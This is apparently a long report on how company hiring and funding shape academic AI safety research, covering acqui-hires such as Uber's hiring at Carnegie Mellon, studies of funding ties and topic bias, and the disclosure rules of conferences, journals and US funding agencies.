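Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, formed DNNresearch in 2012 with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They had just built a system that recognised objects in pictures far better than earlier ones had. The company had no products or other employees. Hinton had realised that technology companies would pay much more for a start-up than for a few academic recruits, so he held an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, which was then independent, bid.

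Google won, and in March 2013 it bought the company for $44 million, according to 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. That is nearly $15 million a person. Google had already given the group $600,000, according to Global Venturing. It also offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's, MIT Technology Review reported.

Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton split his time between the company and the university (ITBusiness.ca's *Google buys U of T neural networks startup*). Hinton became an emeritus professor 16 months later, according to his CV, hosted by the University of Toronto, so the university did not keep him as a part-time regular professor for long. Google also came to control the code for the group's famous image system, and gave it to a museum after Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

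Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Few academics have his reputation or can afford to resign as easily.

DeepMind, by then part of Google, bought two Oxford start-ups in October 2014. Dark Blue Labs worked on language and Vision Factory on recognising objects in images. Three of the seven people who joined DeepMind were professors who kept joint appointments at Oxford, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. One of the others, Karen Simonyan, later co-founded Inflection and went to Microsoft in the 2024 deal.

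Google gave Oxford a "significant seven figure contribution", split between the computer science and engineering departments, according to St Hugh's College's *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind*. DeepMind also offered internships to students and lectures by its researchers. The computer science department thanked the four founders for their efforts in securing the donation (University of Oxford). A group that sells itself together has much more power to ask the buyer to help the university than people who accept separate job offers.

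### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

The National Robotics Engineering Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built machines for companies, NASA and the military. Its clients paid for the research and got a working prototype. By 2015 the center could draw on the university's decades of experience with driverless vehicles, and Uber wanted to replace its drivers with software.

Staff began leaving in January 2015, according to The Verge's report *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon's top robotics lab to build self-driving cars*. On 2 February, Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced a "strategic partnership". Uber would open a technology centre near the campus, work with staff and students on mapping and self-driving vehicles, and fund professorships and fellowships (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). The announcement did not mention that Uber was recruiting the university's staff.

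Most reports say that Uber hired 40 people, though The Verge counted about 50. The centre had between 100 and 150 staff. *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015) lists the 40 as six principal investigators, who lead research projects, and 34 engineers. Uber offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The centre's director, Tony Stentz, also left, along with six of its eight commercialisation specialists, the senior people who turned research into products and helped win new projects. Herman Herman, one of the two remaining specialists, became director.

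Some of the people who left stayed on part-time to finish old projects. An employee told The Verge that they could use the building freely and that nobody checked whether they were working for Uber or the university. The employee was anonymous and plainly unhappy, but there was a real risk of a dispute over inventions.

The centre had brought in an average of $27 million a year from projects. In March 2016 the university expected only $14 million for that financial year, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). The centre had lost between a quarter and two-fifths of its staff but nearly half its income, probably because so many of those who left had won and run contracts. It no longer had to pay those staff, which made the loss less severe.

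A few of the remaining scientists left for other Pittsburgh companies because they feared the centre might close, according to Slashdot's *Carnegie Mellon Struggles After Uber Poaches Top Robotics Researchers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The centre would apparently also have to raise salaries to prevent further departures.

In September 2015 Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and three graduate fellowships in robotics (Walters, 2015, in *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships*). Herman thought Uber had realised the effect of its hiring and wanted to do right by the university. That may be true, but Uber had already promised money for professorships and fellowships in February. The gift was less than half of the centre's $13 million income shortfall in one year. It could also help Uber recruit again.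 Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that the university's graduates were the best source of new employees.

After a year, the research partnership had produced no joint projects. "This is just something we haven't gotten around to," said Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science. Uber's agreement with the University of Arizona had gone better. Uber had paid for specific research that was already under way, and had not made a gift or hired the college's staff.

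### Why the centre recovered

By the time Uber put self-driving cars on Pittsburgh's streets in 2016, the centre had about 115 staff. Herman told Motherboard that the publicity had brought in clients who hadn't known the centre existed. The new staff and projects suggest that his optimism had some basis, although a director has every reason to sound positive.

It helped that Carnegie Mellon was the legal party to its contracts, because Uber could not take the university's agreement with General Motors by hiring its engineers. GM had worked with Carnegie Mellon on self-driving technology since 2000 and had just renewed the agreement. "The agreement we have is with the university," a GM spokesman told TribLIVE for *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center*.

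The Robot Report found that the centre had $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, but no senior staff to oversee them. The centre lost some contracts when the researchers left. A client who chose a university for one scientist may not want to continue with a replacement.

Each project's prospects depended mostly on how much of its team remained. Herman explained that a project could recover quickly if two of its ten people left, but was hard to continue if 90 percent did. The centre finished the work it had promised on two projects and then ended them. Many of its military projects had lost few people and carried on. It also helped that Herman had stayed, since he knew the clients and the work.

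Claire Le Goues, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* (2015) that the press had misread the hire. She called its size an anomaly and said the hire was mostly good for Pittsburgh, where decades of public research were turning into jobs. Moore had left the university for Google, built up its Pittsburgh office, and then returned as dean. Le Goues worried more about undergraduates, who could earn $15 an hour on a summer research project or $20,000 as interns at Facebook. She thought those who never tried research would be unlikely to become academics.

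The case for Uber was that it could build something the university could not. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor who had founded Google's self-driving project, told Popular Science that writing papers was not enough and that somebody had to bring products to market. But Uber asked its new staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, so other researchers could learn less from their work. Uber also gave up building its own driverless cars less than six years after it hired the group to do so. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up in which it also invested $400 million.

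### Virtue AI's three months at Meta

Virtue AI is the clearest recent example in safety research. Its founders included Bo Li of Illinois, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The company tested AI systems for weaknesses and sold software to protect them. Meta was a customer before it hired the team, according to Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* (2026), a Chinese report sympathetic to the founders. Other companies were interested too. Before accepting Meta's offer, the team discussed whether it could stay together, how much research freedom it would have, and what it owed its existing customers.

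On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Virtue AI's three founders and other members of their team were joining Meta's superintelligence lab, on undisclosed terms. Meta did not take the whole company. Li and Song reported to one executive, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. Song became vice president of AI research, according to Hale's (2026) *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*.

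On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI. A spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the company remained focused on safety (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). This is only Meta's account, and "work styles" could mean anything from office habits to a serious disagreement about how to test a model.

The professors may have fared better than their employees, since an engineer who had joined Virtue AI straight from a doctorate would have no university post to go back to. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the dismissals, described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of a research centre there.

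Other companies may have lost an outside tester. Virtue AI had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards institute. A frontier lab would have good reason not to show an unreleased model to a competitor's employees. Something similar happened in 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI then said they would look for other suppliers (*Meta Befriends Scale AI*).

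A company could empty a university safety group more easily than Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, because safety groups are usually much smaller. Suppose a frontier lab hired Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, and five of the six researchers in her group. The university would still hold her grants, but the one remaining researcher could not do all the work. If that researcher were a doctoral student, the university would also have to find a new supervisor, and it might have nobody else who knew the subject.

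## Do company ties change what researchers study and conclude?

Company ties are common among academics who study AI and other digital technology, and there is some evidence that they affect which topics get attention. Nobody appears to have tested whether they change the conclusions of AI safety research. The best evidence on conclusions comes from medicine, where sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do.

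### How common are the ties?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 52 percent had received a grant or award from one of these companies. Among the 33 who had also published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58 percent, or 97 percent if doctoral funding, internships, consulting and past jobs were also counted.

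The 97 percent figure leaves out 16 AI ethics professors who had published too little about their careers to be classified. With them included, the share would be 65 percent if none had a tie and 98 percent if all did. An internship decades earlier also counted as much as a current grant. Ethics researchers did not stand out either, since 58 percent of AI professors in general had received company grants. The count is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic.

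*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measured company funding by paper instead of by professor. It covered about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used a database of the funders that authors thank in their acknowledgements. The company-funded share, which includes commercial funders outside Big Tech, rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, it was 10 percent overall, while public and charitable funders supported 51 percent of papers. The count misses gifts, free computing time and access to models unless authors acknowledge them.

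The most thorough search for ties comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked public records for each author's links to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. A link could be funding, a job, or a paper written with a company's employee. Such a link appeared somewhere in 20 percent of the articles, but the search found one for 49 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because when the researchers read journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

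| Study | What it counts | What makes a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science professors at four universities, where funding is known | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language processing papers, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
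| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | Social media articles in leading journals | Recent funding, employment or joint work for any author | 49% |

These figures are compatible because the studies count ties differently. The first study counts a professor who won a Google award in 2008 as having a tie for life, while the second counts a tie only when a paper thanks a company. Counting by paper also raises the share when one author with a tie is enough for the whole paper to count. In the social media study, 21 percent of authors had a tie, but 49 percent of articles had at least one such author. None of the four studies counts AI safety researchers separately.

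### Four routes of influence

Suppose Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, wants to know whether a company's chatbot gives safe medical advice. The company's money could alter her result by leading her to choose a lenient test. It could also lead her to run a strict test but not publish the result, or to change her topic to how patients could ask better questions. The company could even influence the evidence without influencing any researcher, by passing her over and funding a colleague who had always used the lenient test.

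Changing a result rarely requires fraud, because honest researchers make many choices that affect the answer. In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in several studies of Meta's platforms. One internal study of benefits to well-being used a looser threshold than usual for calling a finding significant. The research on the 2020 election used a stricter one, which corrected for the number of comparisons the team had made. It found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, which was not significant after the correction but would have been under the looser threshold. Such differences could lead a reader to believe in the benefits and doubt the harms. They are not evidence that Meta rigged the research, since the correction was good practice and outside academics had the final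 say over the election papers.

Companies can also put direct pressure on their own staff. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, according to leaked documents described by Abdalla and Abdalla. A professor who co-writes a paper with those scientists may have to get it through Google's review too.

Unpublished results are harder to study, since outsiders usually learn of them only from leaks. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. They said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reports that one of its measures against hate speech failed, although the company has presumably tried some that failed.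 University researchers usually keep the right to publish, but academics who move to companies publish much less.

Company funding can mislead the public by changing what researchers study, even if every paper is correct. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but the more people hear about exercise, the less they may think about sugar. An AI company could do the same by paying for good research on careless users and none on the design of its product.

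### How a field can change when nobody changes their mind

Industrial selection, in which companies influence research by choosing whom to support, is the least visible of the four routes because it can happen even when everyone involved behaves well.

Company funding can lower the share of papers that report faults in AI models even if no researcher changes a result, hides a paper or switches topics. Suppose 100 university groups test AI models and each publishes ten papers a year. Half the groups use methods that find a fault 30 percent of the time, and the other half use methods that find one 10 percent of the time. Together they publish 1,000 papers, of which 200, or 20 percent, report a fault. If a company then gives the second half enough money and computing power to double their output, the total rises to 1,500 papers, of which 250, or 16.7 percent, report a fault.

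The effect grows if productive groups also train more students. Suppose new groups replace the old ones and adopt each of the two methods in proportion to the papers published with it. A third of the new groups will then use the method that finds more faults. If the company keeps doubling the output of the groups it likes, the share of papers that report a fault falls to 14 percent.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that company funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone. Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether the drugs kept patients alive, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, tested whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

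Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard even among scientists with no company money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

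Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth had held the same views before any company paid him. Many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Companies also funded Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, until he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more strictly. They then cancelled his contracts, so they didn't need to argue with him.

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers to test whether selection alone could cause such a failure. The researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and one that works 45 percent. Each researcher's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. The researchers share their data and update their beliefs rationally. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most often a productive researcher.

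In the simulation, a company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the worse treatment look better than it is. The more the company pays, the less likely the research community is to settle on the better treatment. The simulated researchers can't be swayed by money, so the effect must come entirely from the company's choice of whom to fund. If all the researchers use the same method, the company has no reason to fund one over another, and the effect disappears.

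Independent funding doesn't necessarily help. When the simulation added a public funder that backed the most productive researchers, the community did worse, because company money had made some of them productive. The community did better when the public funder ignored work the company had paid for.

The simulation assumes that the company's product is the worse one, but in AI safety, often nobody knows which method is right. In the example of the 100 groups, the method that finds more faults may be raising false alarms. If so, the company has backed the more accurate groups, and its money has improved the evidence. Industrial selection is a reason to ask why a company prefers a method, but it doesn't show that the method is bad.

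There is some evidence that academics with company ties help decide which papers get published. In the 2026 social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 34 percent of academic editors had a company tie, compared with 21 percent of authors. Authors with six or more articles in the leading journals studied almost always had a tie.

### What drug research shows

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked (margin of error 17 to 37 percent) and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19 to 51 percent). At that rate, if 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers compared findings about harm,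 too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when researchers interpret the results, and a reader who checks only the method would miss it.

The rest could arise because companies compare their drugs with weak alternatives or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The economist Tamar Oostrom has found strong evidence that unpublished trials matter, though her study could not capture all of them, according to Drug Discovery News. More innocently, companies might prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

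Cochrane gave a moderate quality rating to the evidence on whether products worked and a low rating to the evidence on conclusions. Still, the pattern appears across so many studies that it would be surprising if AI research did not show it too.

Funding bias may be harder to see in AI research than in drug research, because the result a funder wants is less obvious. A drug company wants studies to show that its drug works, but an AI company may be happy to fund a paper that finds a fault in its model if it can fix the fault or if its competitors' models are worse. Evidence that a model is dangerous can also make the model sound impressive. Anyone repeating the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship for AI safety would first have to decide what counts as a favourable result, and for which company.

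### What studies of AI research show

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of company-funded and independent AI safety papers. The closest studies examine research topics, and most compare researchers by employer rather than by funder.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use, and divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. Such risks came up in 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers.

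According to their counts, universities devoted about 1.5 percent of their papers to misinformation, compared with 0.5 percent for companies. The gap was nearly as wide for medical uses. Companies devoted more of their papers to accuracy, which covers problems such as invented facts and coding errors (1.6 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for universities). This is roughly consistent with companies studying the faults their customers complain about. The keyword search found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but it may have missed papers that use other words.

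These numbers don't measure how company money affects academics, because a Berkeley professor with a gift from Google counts as a university researcher here. If such gifts pull professors towards topics the companies prefer, they also make the two groups look more alike. The small overall gap could therefore mean that ties have either little effect or a large one.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent of the papers used evidence from deployed systems, and about 1 percent studied people.

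Companies could have caused this by keeping their data to themselves, but the publication venues could also explain it. Machine learning and language processing conferences, which favor experiments that a researcher can run on a computer and score automatically, published 97 percent of the papers. A fifth of the papers are about attacking models, so the topics don't look chosen to protect companies' image. Only 1.3 percent covered scheming, dangerous capabilities and related risks, even though frontier labs often discuss these risks in public.

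The clearest link between ties and topics comes from social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 articles in their 2026 study into five subjects. Authors with company ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms behave. That pattern would suit companies that prefer attention on their users rather than their algorithms. The researchers say they can't tell whether the companies changed anyone's interests or supported people whose interests already suited the companies.

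For AI in general, the differences are smaller. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, 77 percent of the citations in company-funded papers went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 72 percent for papers that named no funder. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than average, which the paper's full title calls "greater insularity", but the same tendency was stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none.

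Some evidence about results exists, but it concerns tests that companies run or pay for, not academics' conclusions. Independent testers often get substantially lower scores for a model than its developer reported, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Comparisons are difficult partly because developers frequently phrase the questions in non-standard ways.

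The same paper describes the dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI funded its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Readers had good reason to want a second test, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that a mathematician changed anything.

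### Did the money or the success come first?

Company-funded AI papers are cited more than others. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. This difference does not by itself show that company money makes research more influential.

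But companies may simply fund people who are already successful. A well-known professor at a famous university is likely to win more grants of every kind and to get more citations with or without them. Funding also explains very little of the variation between papers. Its correlation with citations is only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. (The paper puts this at 13 percent, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation.)

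Yue's study of dual appointments compared papers by the same person and still found more citations for the company papers, so fame is probably not the whole explanation. But company teams also have better computers and more staff, which could lead to more citations without biasing the papers.

The same doubt applies to conclusions. If academics with company grants write more favorable papers about AI, the grants may have changed their views, or the companies may have chosen people who already held favorable ones. The difference matters a great deal to a professor accused of bias, but less to the field as a whole. In the case of the heart drugs, Morganroth's sincerity did not protect patients.

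A company could help settle the question by sharing its grant records. OpenAI, for example, had to turn down most applicants for its mental health grants. It could let outsiders compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost. The two groups should have been about equally good and equally friendly to OpenAI beforehand, so a difference in their later conclusions would probably be due to the money. This comparison would not detect industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose views already favor it. For that, someone would have to compare all the applicants' earlier views with OpenAI's choices.

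### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

Critics of industry funding often cite the tobacco industry, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla describe the research council that American tobacco companies set up in the 1950s. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 papers, but most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous but funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. At a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

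Much of this research was good, and the scientists who did it were often distinguished. This shows that a company can use honest work to improve its image and draw attention away from its product, so the honesty of AI academics doesn't settle whether the companies gain from funding them.

In other ways the comparison with tobacco is poor. Nobody has a similar archive of documents from AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intended to influence academics. They also accept that these companies have done much more good than tobacco companies. Frontier labs openly warn about AI and pay academics to look for its dangers, whereas the tobacco council would not fund anyone who thought smoking was dangerous.

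AI companies can also fix many of the faults that researchers find. A company that learns of a way past its safeguards can block it and keep selling the model, whereas cigarette companies had no comparable fix for their product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that asbestos and oil companies hid what they knew when no remedy would have preserved their profits. By the same reasoning, the AI research most at risk concerns harms that a company can't remove without losing sales. For example, if people become dependent on a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, the remedy is to make it less pleasant. The lack of papers on this subject in Strauss and colleagues' collection fits that prediction, though academics may just have lacked the data.

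Researchers outside an AI company can't study its internal models or its users' conversations without its help. In this respect they are worse off than tobacco researchers, who could buy cigarettes and follow smokers for decades without asking a tobacco company.

### Does money bias researchers more than their colleagues do?

Some academics think the worry about company money is misdirected. The philosopher Victor Kumar argued this in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a reply to an open letter about disclosure organised by two other philosophers, O'Connor and Callender. They feared, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, that companies might skew research on AI ethics.

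Kumar is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the industry. He agrees that authors should disclose such money, but he objects that most work on AI ethics is already hostile to AI, so a few authors with company funding make the field more balanced. Philosophers find it easier to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and they win grants by identifying problems. They also have personal reasons to dislike the technology, since students use it to write essays and it could lower the status of people who think for a living. Kumar believes these pressures distort philosophy more than the companies do.

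Kumar adds that charities can skew research too. He cites the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding in the United States and has put social justice first in all its grants since 2020. In his essay, he acknowledges a grant from another charity, the John Templeton Foundation. Google has similarly questioned research by one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle, a Google rival, was paying for it.

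Craig Callender replied, in the comments on the article he wrote with O'Connor, that a funded minority can do great damage even if Kumar is right about the balance of the field. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, he said, and only a handful of scientists led the denial of climate change. Companies could still put those few forward in Congress, in court and in the press. Kumar answered that he had been addressing the fear that companies would flood the field, and repeated that professional and social pressures were the bigger problem.

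Kumar and Callender are partly talking about different things, since Kumar is describing the average article and Callender the articles that reach a legislator. A hundred essays on how chatbots weaken students' judgement would not correct one misleading report on whether a particular model is safe to release. Kumar also gives no count of critical and favourable articles, and neither writer measures how much any of these pressures changes what people write. But Kumar is right that a researcher without company money can still be biased.

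His argument is less convincing for technical safety research, where the social pressures differ. Philosophers may win their colleagues' approval by attacking AI companies, but many computer scientists, like those Stephen Casper knew at MIT, can imagine working for one. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that the AI safety community looks down on traditional academia because it thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. A young safety researcher who wants to impress colleagues may therefore have good reason to please the companies, even without a grant from any of them.

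## What ties must researchers disclose, and does disclosure work?

Several leading AI conferences require authors to disclose who funded their work, but nobody routinely checks these disclosures. Experiments suggest that disclosure makes readers more cautious but doesn't help them judge how cautious to be, and that it can make biased advice worse.

One paper can involve three separate declarations. In a funding statement, the authors tell readers who paid for the work and who else pays them. They also declare conflicts of interest so that their colleagues, relatives and former students don't review the paper. In a financial-interest report, they tell the university about their outside income and assets. Little information passes between these systems, so a professor can truthfully claim to have disclosed shares that only a university office knows about.

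The case for disclosing ties to readers comes mostly from medicine. People may disagree about whether a tie is a conflict of interest, so readers need the facts to judge for themselves, according to *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

### What authors must tell readers

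AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose their funding and discuss the broader impact of their work. It replaced the impact discussion with a checklist in 2021, but it still requires funding disclosures.

In 2020, NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* asked authors to disclose any outside support for the work in the previous 36 months, such as money, hardware or cloud computing. It also asked about other financial relationships over the same period that might seem to influence the paper, however small the sums. The sample answers included a sabbatical at a company, a part-time job, and travel paid for by a foundation.

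The questions have changed little since 2020. NeurIPS (2026) adds data labelling to the examples of support and lets authors leave out their main employer, which readers can already see. The 2020 instructions covered "interactions" with relevant organisations, while the current ones cover "financial relationships". An unpaid adviser to an AI company might have felt obliged to disclose the role under the old wording, but has little reason to under the new one.

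NeurIPS does not mention shares in its disclosure instructions. Shares are plainly a financial relationship, but NeurIPS then asks for "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid", and shares in a start-up may never have paid anything, so an honest author could leave them out. NeurIPS doesn't name API credits either, but they are hard to distinguish from cloud computing, which it does name.

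ICML asks for disclosure earlier, when authors submit a paper. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires them to declare financial and other substantive conflicts. The example is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product, which describes a good deal of AI safety research. Only the program chairs and the integrity chair see the declaration, though the program chairs can pass limited details to reviewers. If ICML accepts the paper, the final version must include a brief summary of conflicts and funding. The rule doesn't say how far back authors must look, so they decide whether to declare a gift from four years ago.

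ICLR requires much less. Its 2027 guidelines require authors to state how they used AI but only recommend an ethics statement, where authors can raise conflicts of interest and sponsorship if they think these matter. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should report possible conflicts, including those from funding (ICLR), but they can still submit a complete paper without mentioning funding.

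FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had a broader rule in 2022. The conference asked authors to disclose any relationship with, or interest in, an organisation that their paper might affect, including through consulting, speaking fees and patents. It told them to disclose if in doubt and assured them that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias".

Journals often ask for more than conferences do. *Philosophy of Science* requires authors to list all restricted research funding from the past 36 months, whether or not it supported the article. Funding is restricted if its source limits how the researcher can use it. According to Cambridge University Press's *Publishing ethics*, authors must disclose unrestricted funds and other ties only if these could reasonably seem relevant. A company's unrestricted gift therefore falls under the weaker rule, even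 though such gifts can also influence a professor.

| Venue | What counts as a tie | Period | Unpaid roles | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Support for the work, and other relevant financial relationships of any size | 36 months | Not covered | Readers |
| ICML, 2026 | Any substantive conflict that could seem to influence the paper | None given | Covered if substantive | Chairs at submission; readers get a summary |
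| ICLR, 2027 | Whatever the authors choose to raise | None given | Authors' choice | Reviewers and readers, if the authors write a statement |
| FAccT, 2022 | Any relationship with an organisation the paper might affect | 36 months | Covered by the broad wording | Readers |
| *Philosophy of Science* | All restricted funding, plus other relevant ties | 36 months for restricted funding | Covered if relevant | Editors during review, then readers |

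ICML has the clearest penalties for a false answer. It can reject the paper, or all of the author's papers, and it keeps a list of offenders that other conferences and journals can ask to see. NeurIPS specifies no penalty in its funding rule, but it can revoke a paper's publication for breaches of its ethics code. *Philosophy of Science* invites anyone who suspects a hidden interest to tell the editor.

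These penalties matter only if somebody notices the missing disclosure. In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals have few formal ways to check what authors declare. They also found several papers that listed a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. They blame loose norms more than dishonesty, since many researchers seem to think their ties are irrelevant. But they want journals to treat nondisclosure as an ethical offence, with penalties that could include mandatory retraction.

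### Who may review the paper

Conflict checks exist to make peer review fair, and they cover different ties. Authors and reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML list their employers from the past three years on OpenReview, the website that manages submissions. OpenReview then hides each paper from reviewers who have listed the same institution as an author. NeurIPS tells people to include sabbaticals and consulting that takes up 20 percent of their time.

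Authors also list personal conflicts. At ICML, these include relatives, close friends, recent collaborators, and doctoral advisers and advisees. The conference asks authors not to name whole institutions too freely, and to record an internship as a link with particular people instead.

These checks don't normally cover gifts, credits or shares. A professor with a large grant from Google can review a paper about Google's models if neither the professor nor the authors have worked there. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report several cases of academics who edited or reviewed research relevant to a company that had given them substantial funding.

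Both conferences punish false entries made to influence who reviews a paper. NeurIPS can reject the paper without review, and ICML can reject everything the author has submitted. These penalties are justified, because some researchers have tried to get friends to review their work. But as a result, the rules are stricter about inventing a conflict of interest to avoid a harsh reviewer than about failing to declare a consulting fee.

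### What the university knows

American universities collect financial disclosures from researchers largely because federal agencies require it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much academic computer science, and the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, funds medical research. Both require universities to ask the researchers on their grants about financial interests related to their work, including those of spouses and dependent children. The NSF's reporting threshold has long been $10,000. The Public Health Service lowered its threshold to $5,000 in a 2011 revision.

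| | National Science Foundation | Public Health Service |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from a company | More than $10,000 in a year | More than $5,000 in a year |
| Shares in a listed company | Worth more than $10,000, or over 5 percent of the company | More than $5,000, adding payments and shares together |
| Shares in a private start-up | The same limits | Any amount |
| When the agency hears | If the university cannot manage the conflict | Whenever the university finds a conflict |
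| What the rule opens to the public | Nothing | Basic details of senior researchers' conflicts, online or on request |

A university official decides whether a professor's financial interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the university writes a management plan. The plan may require the professor to disclose the tie in papers, have an independent person check the data, hand part of the project to a colleague, or sell any shares involved.

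The federal rules cover researchers' personal financial interests. A company's gift goes to the university, so a professor would not report it as a personal interest, however much the lab depended on it. Conference disclosures reveal gifts more reliably than shares, and the reverse is true of university disclosures, so a reader would need both to learn about all of a researcher's ties.

The public seldom sees the reports that researchers file with their universities. These cover private matters such as a spouse's income, and universities generally keep them confidential. The Public Health Service requires a university to post confirmed conflicts online or disclose them within five working days of a written request, but the rule covers only senior people on the grant, and anyone making a request has to know which researcher to ask about. Neither federal rule applies to a professor with no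 federal grant, though many universities ask all their academics for similar reports.

California is more open. A professor who leads privately funded research at one of its state universities must declare personal financial interests in the sponsor on a state form that anyone can ask to see.

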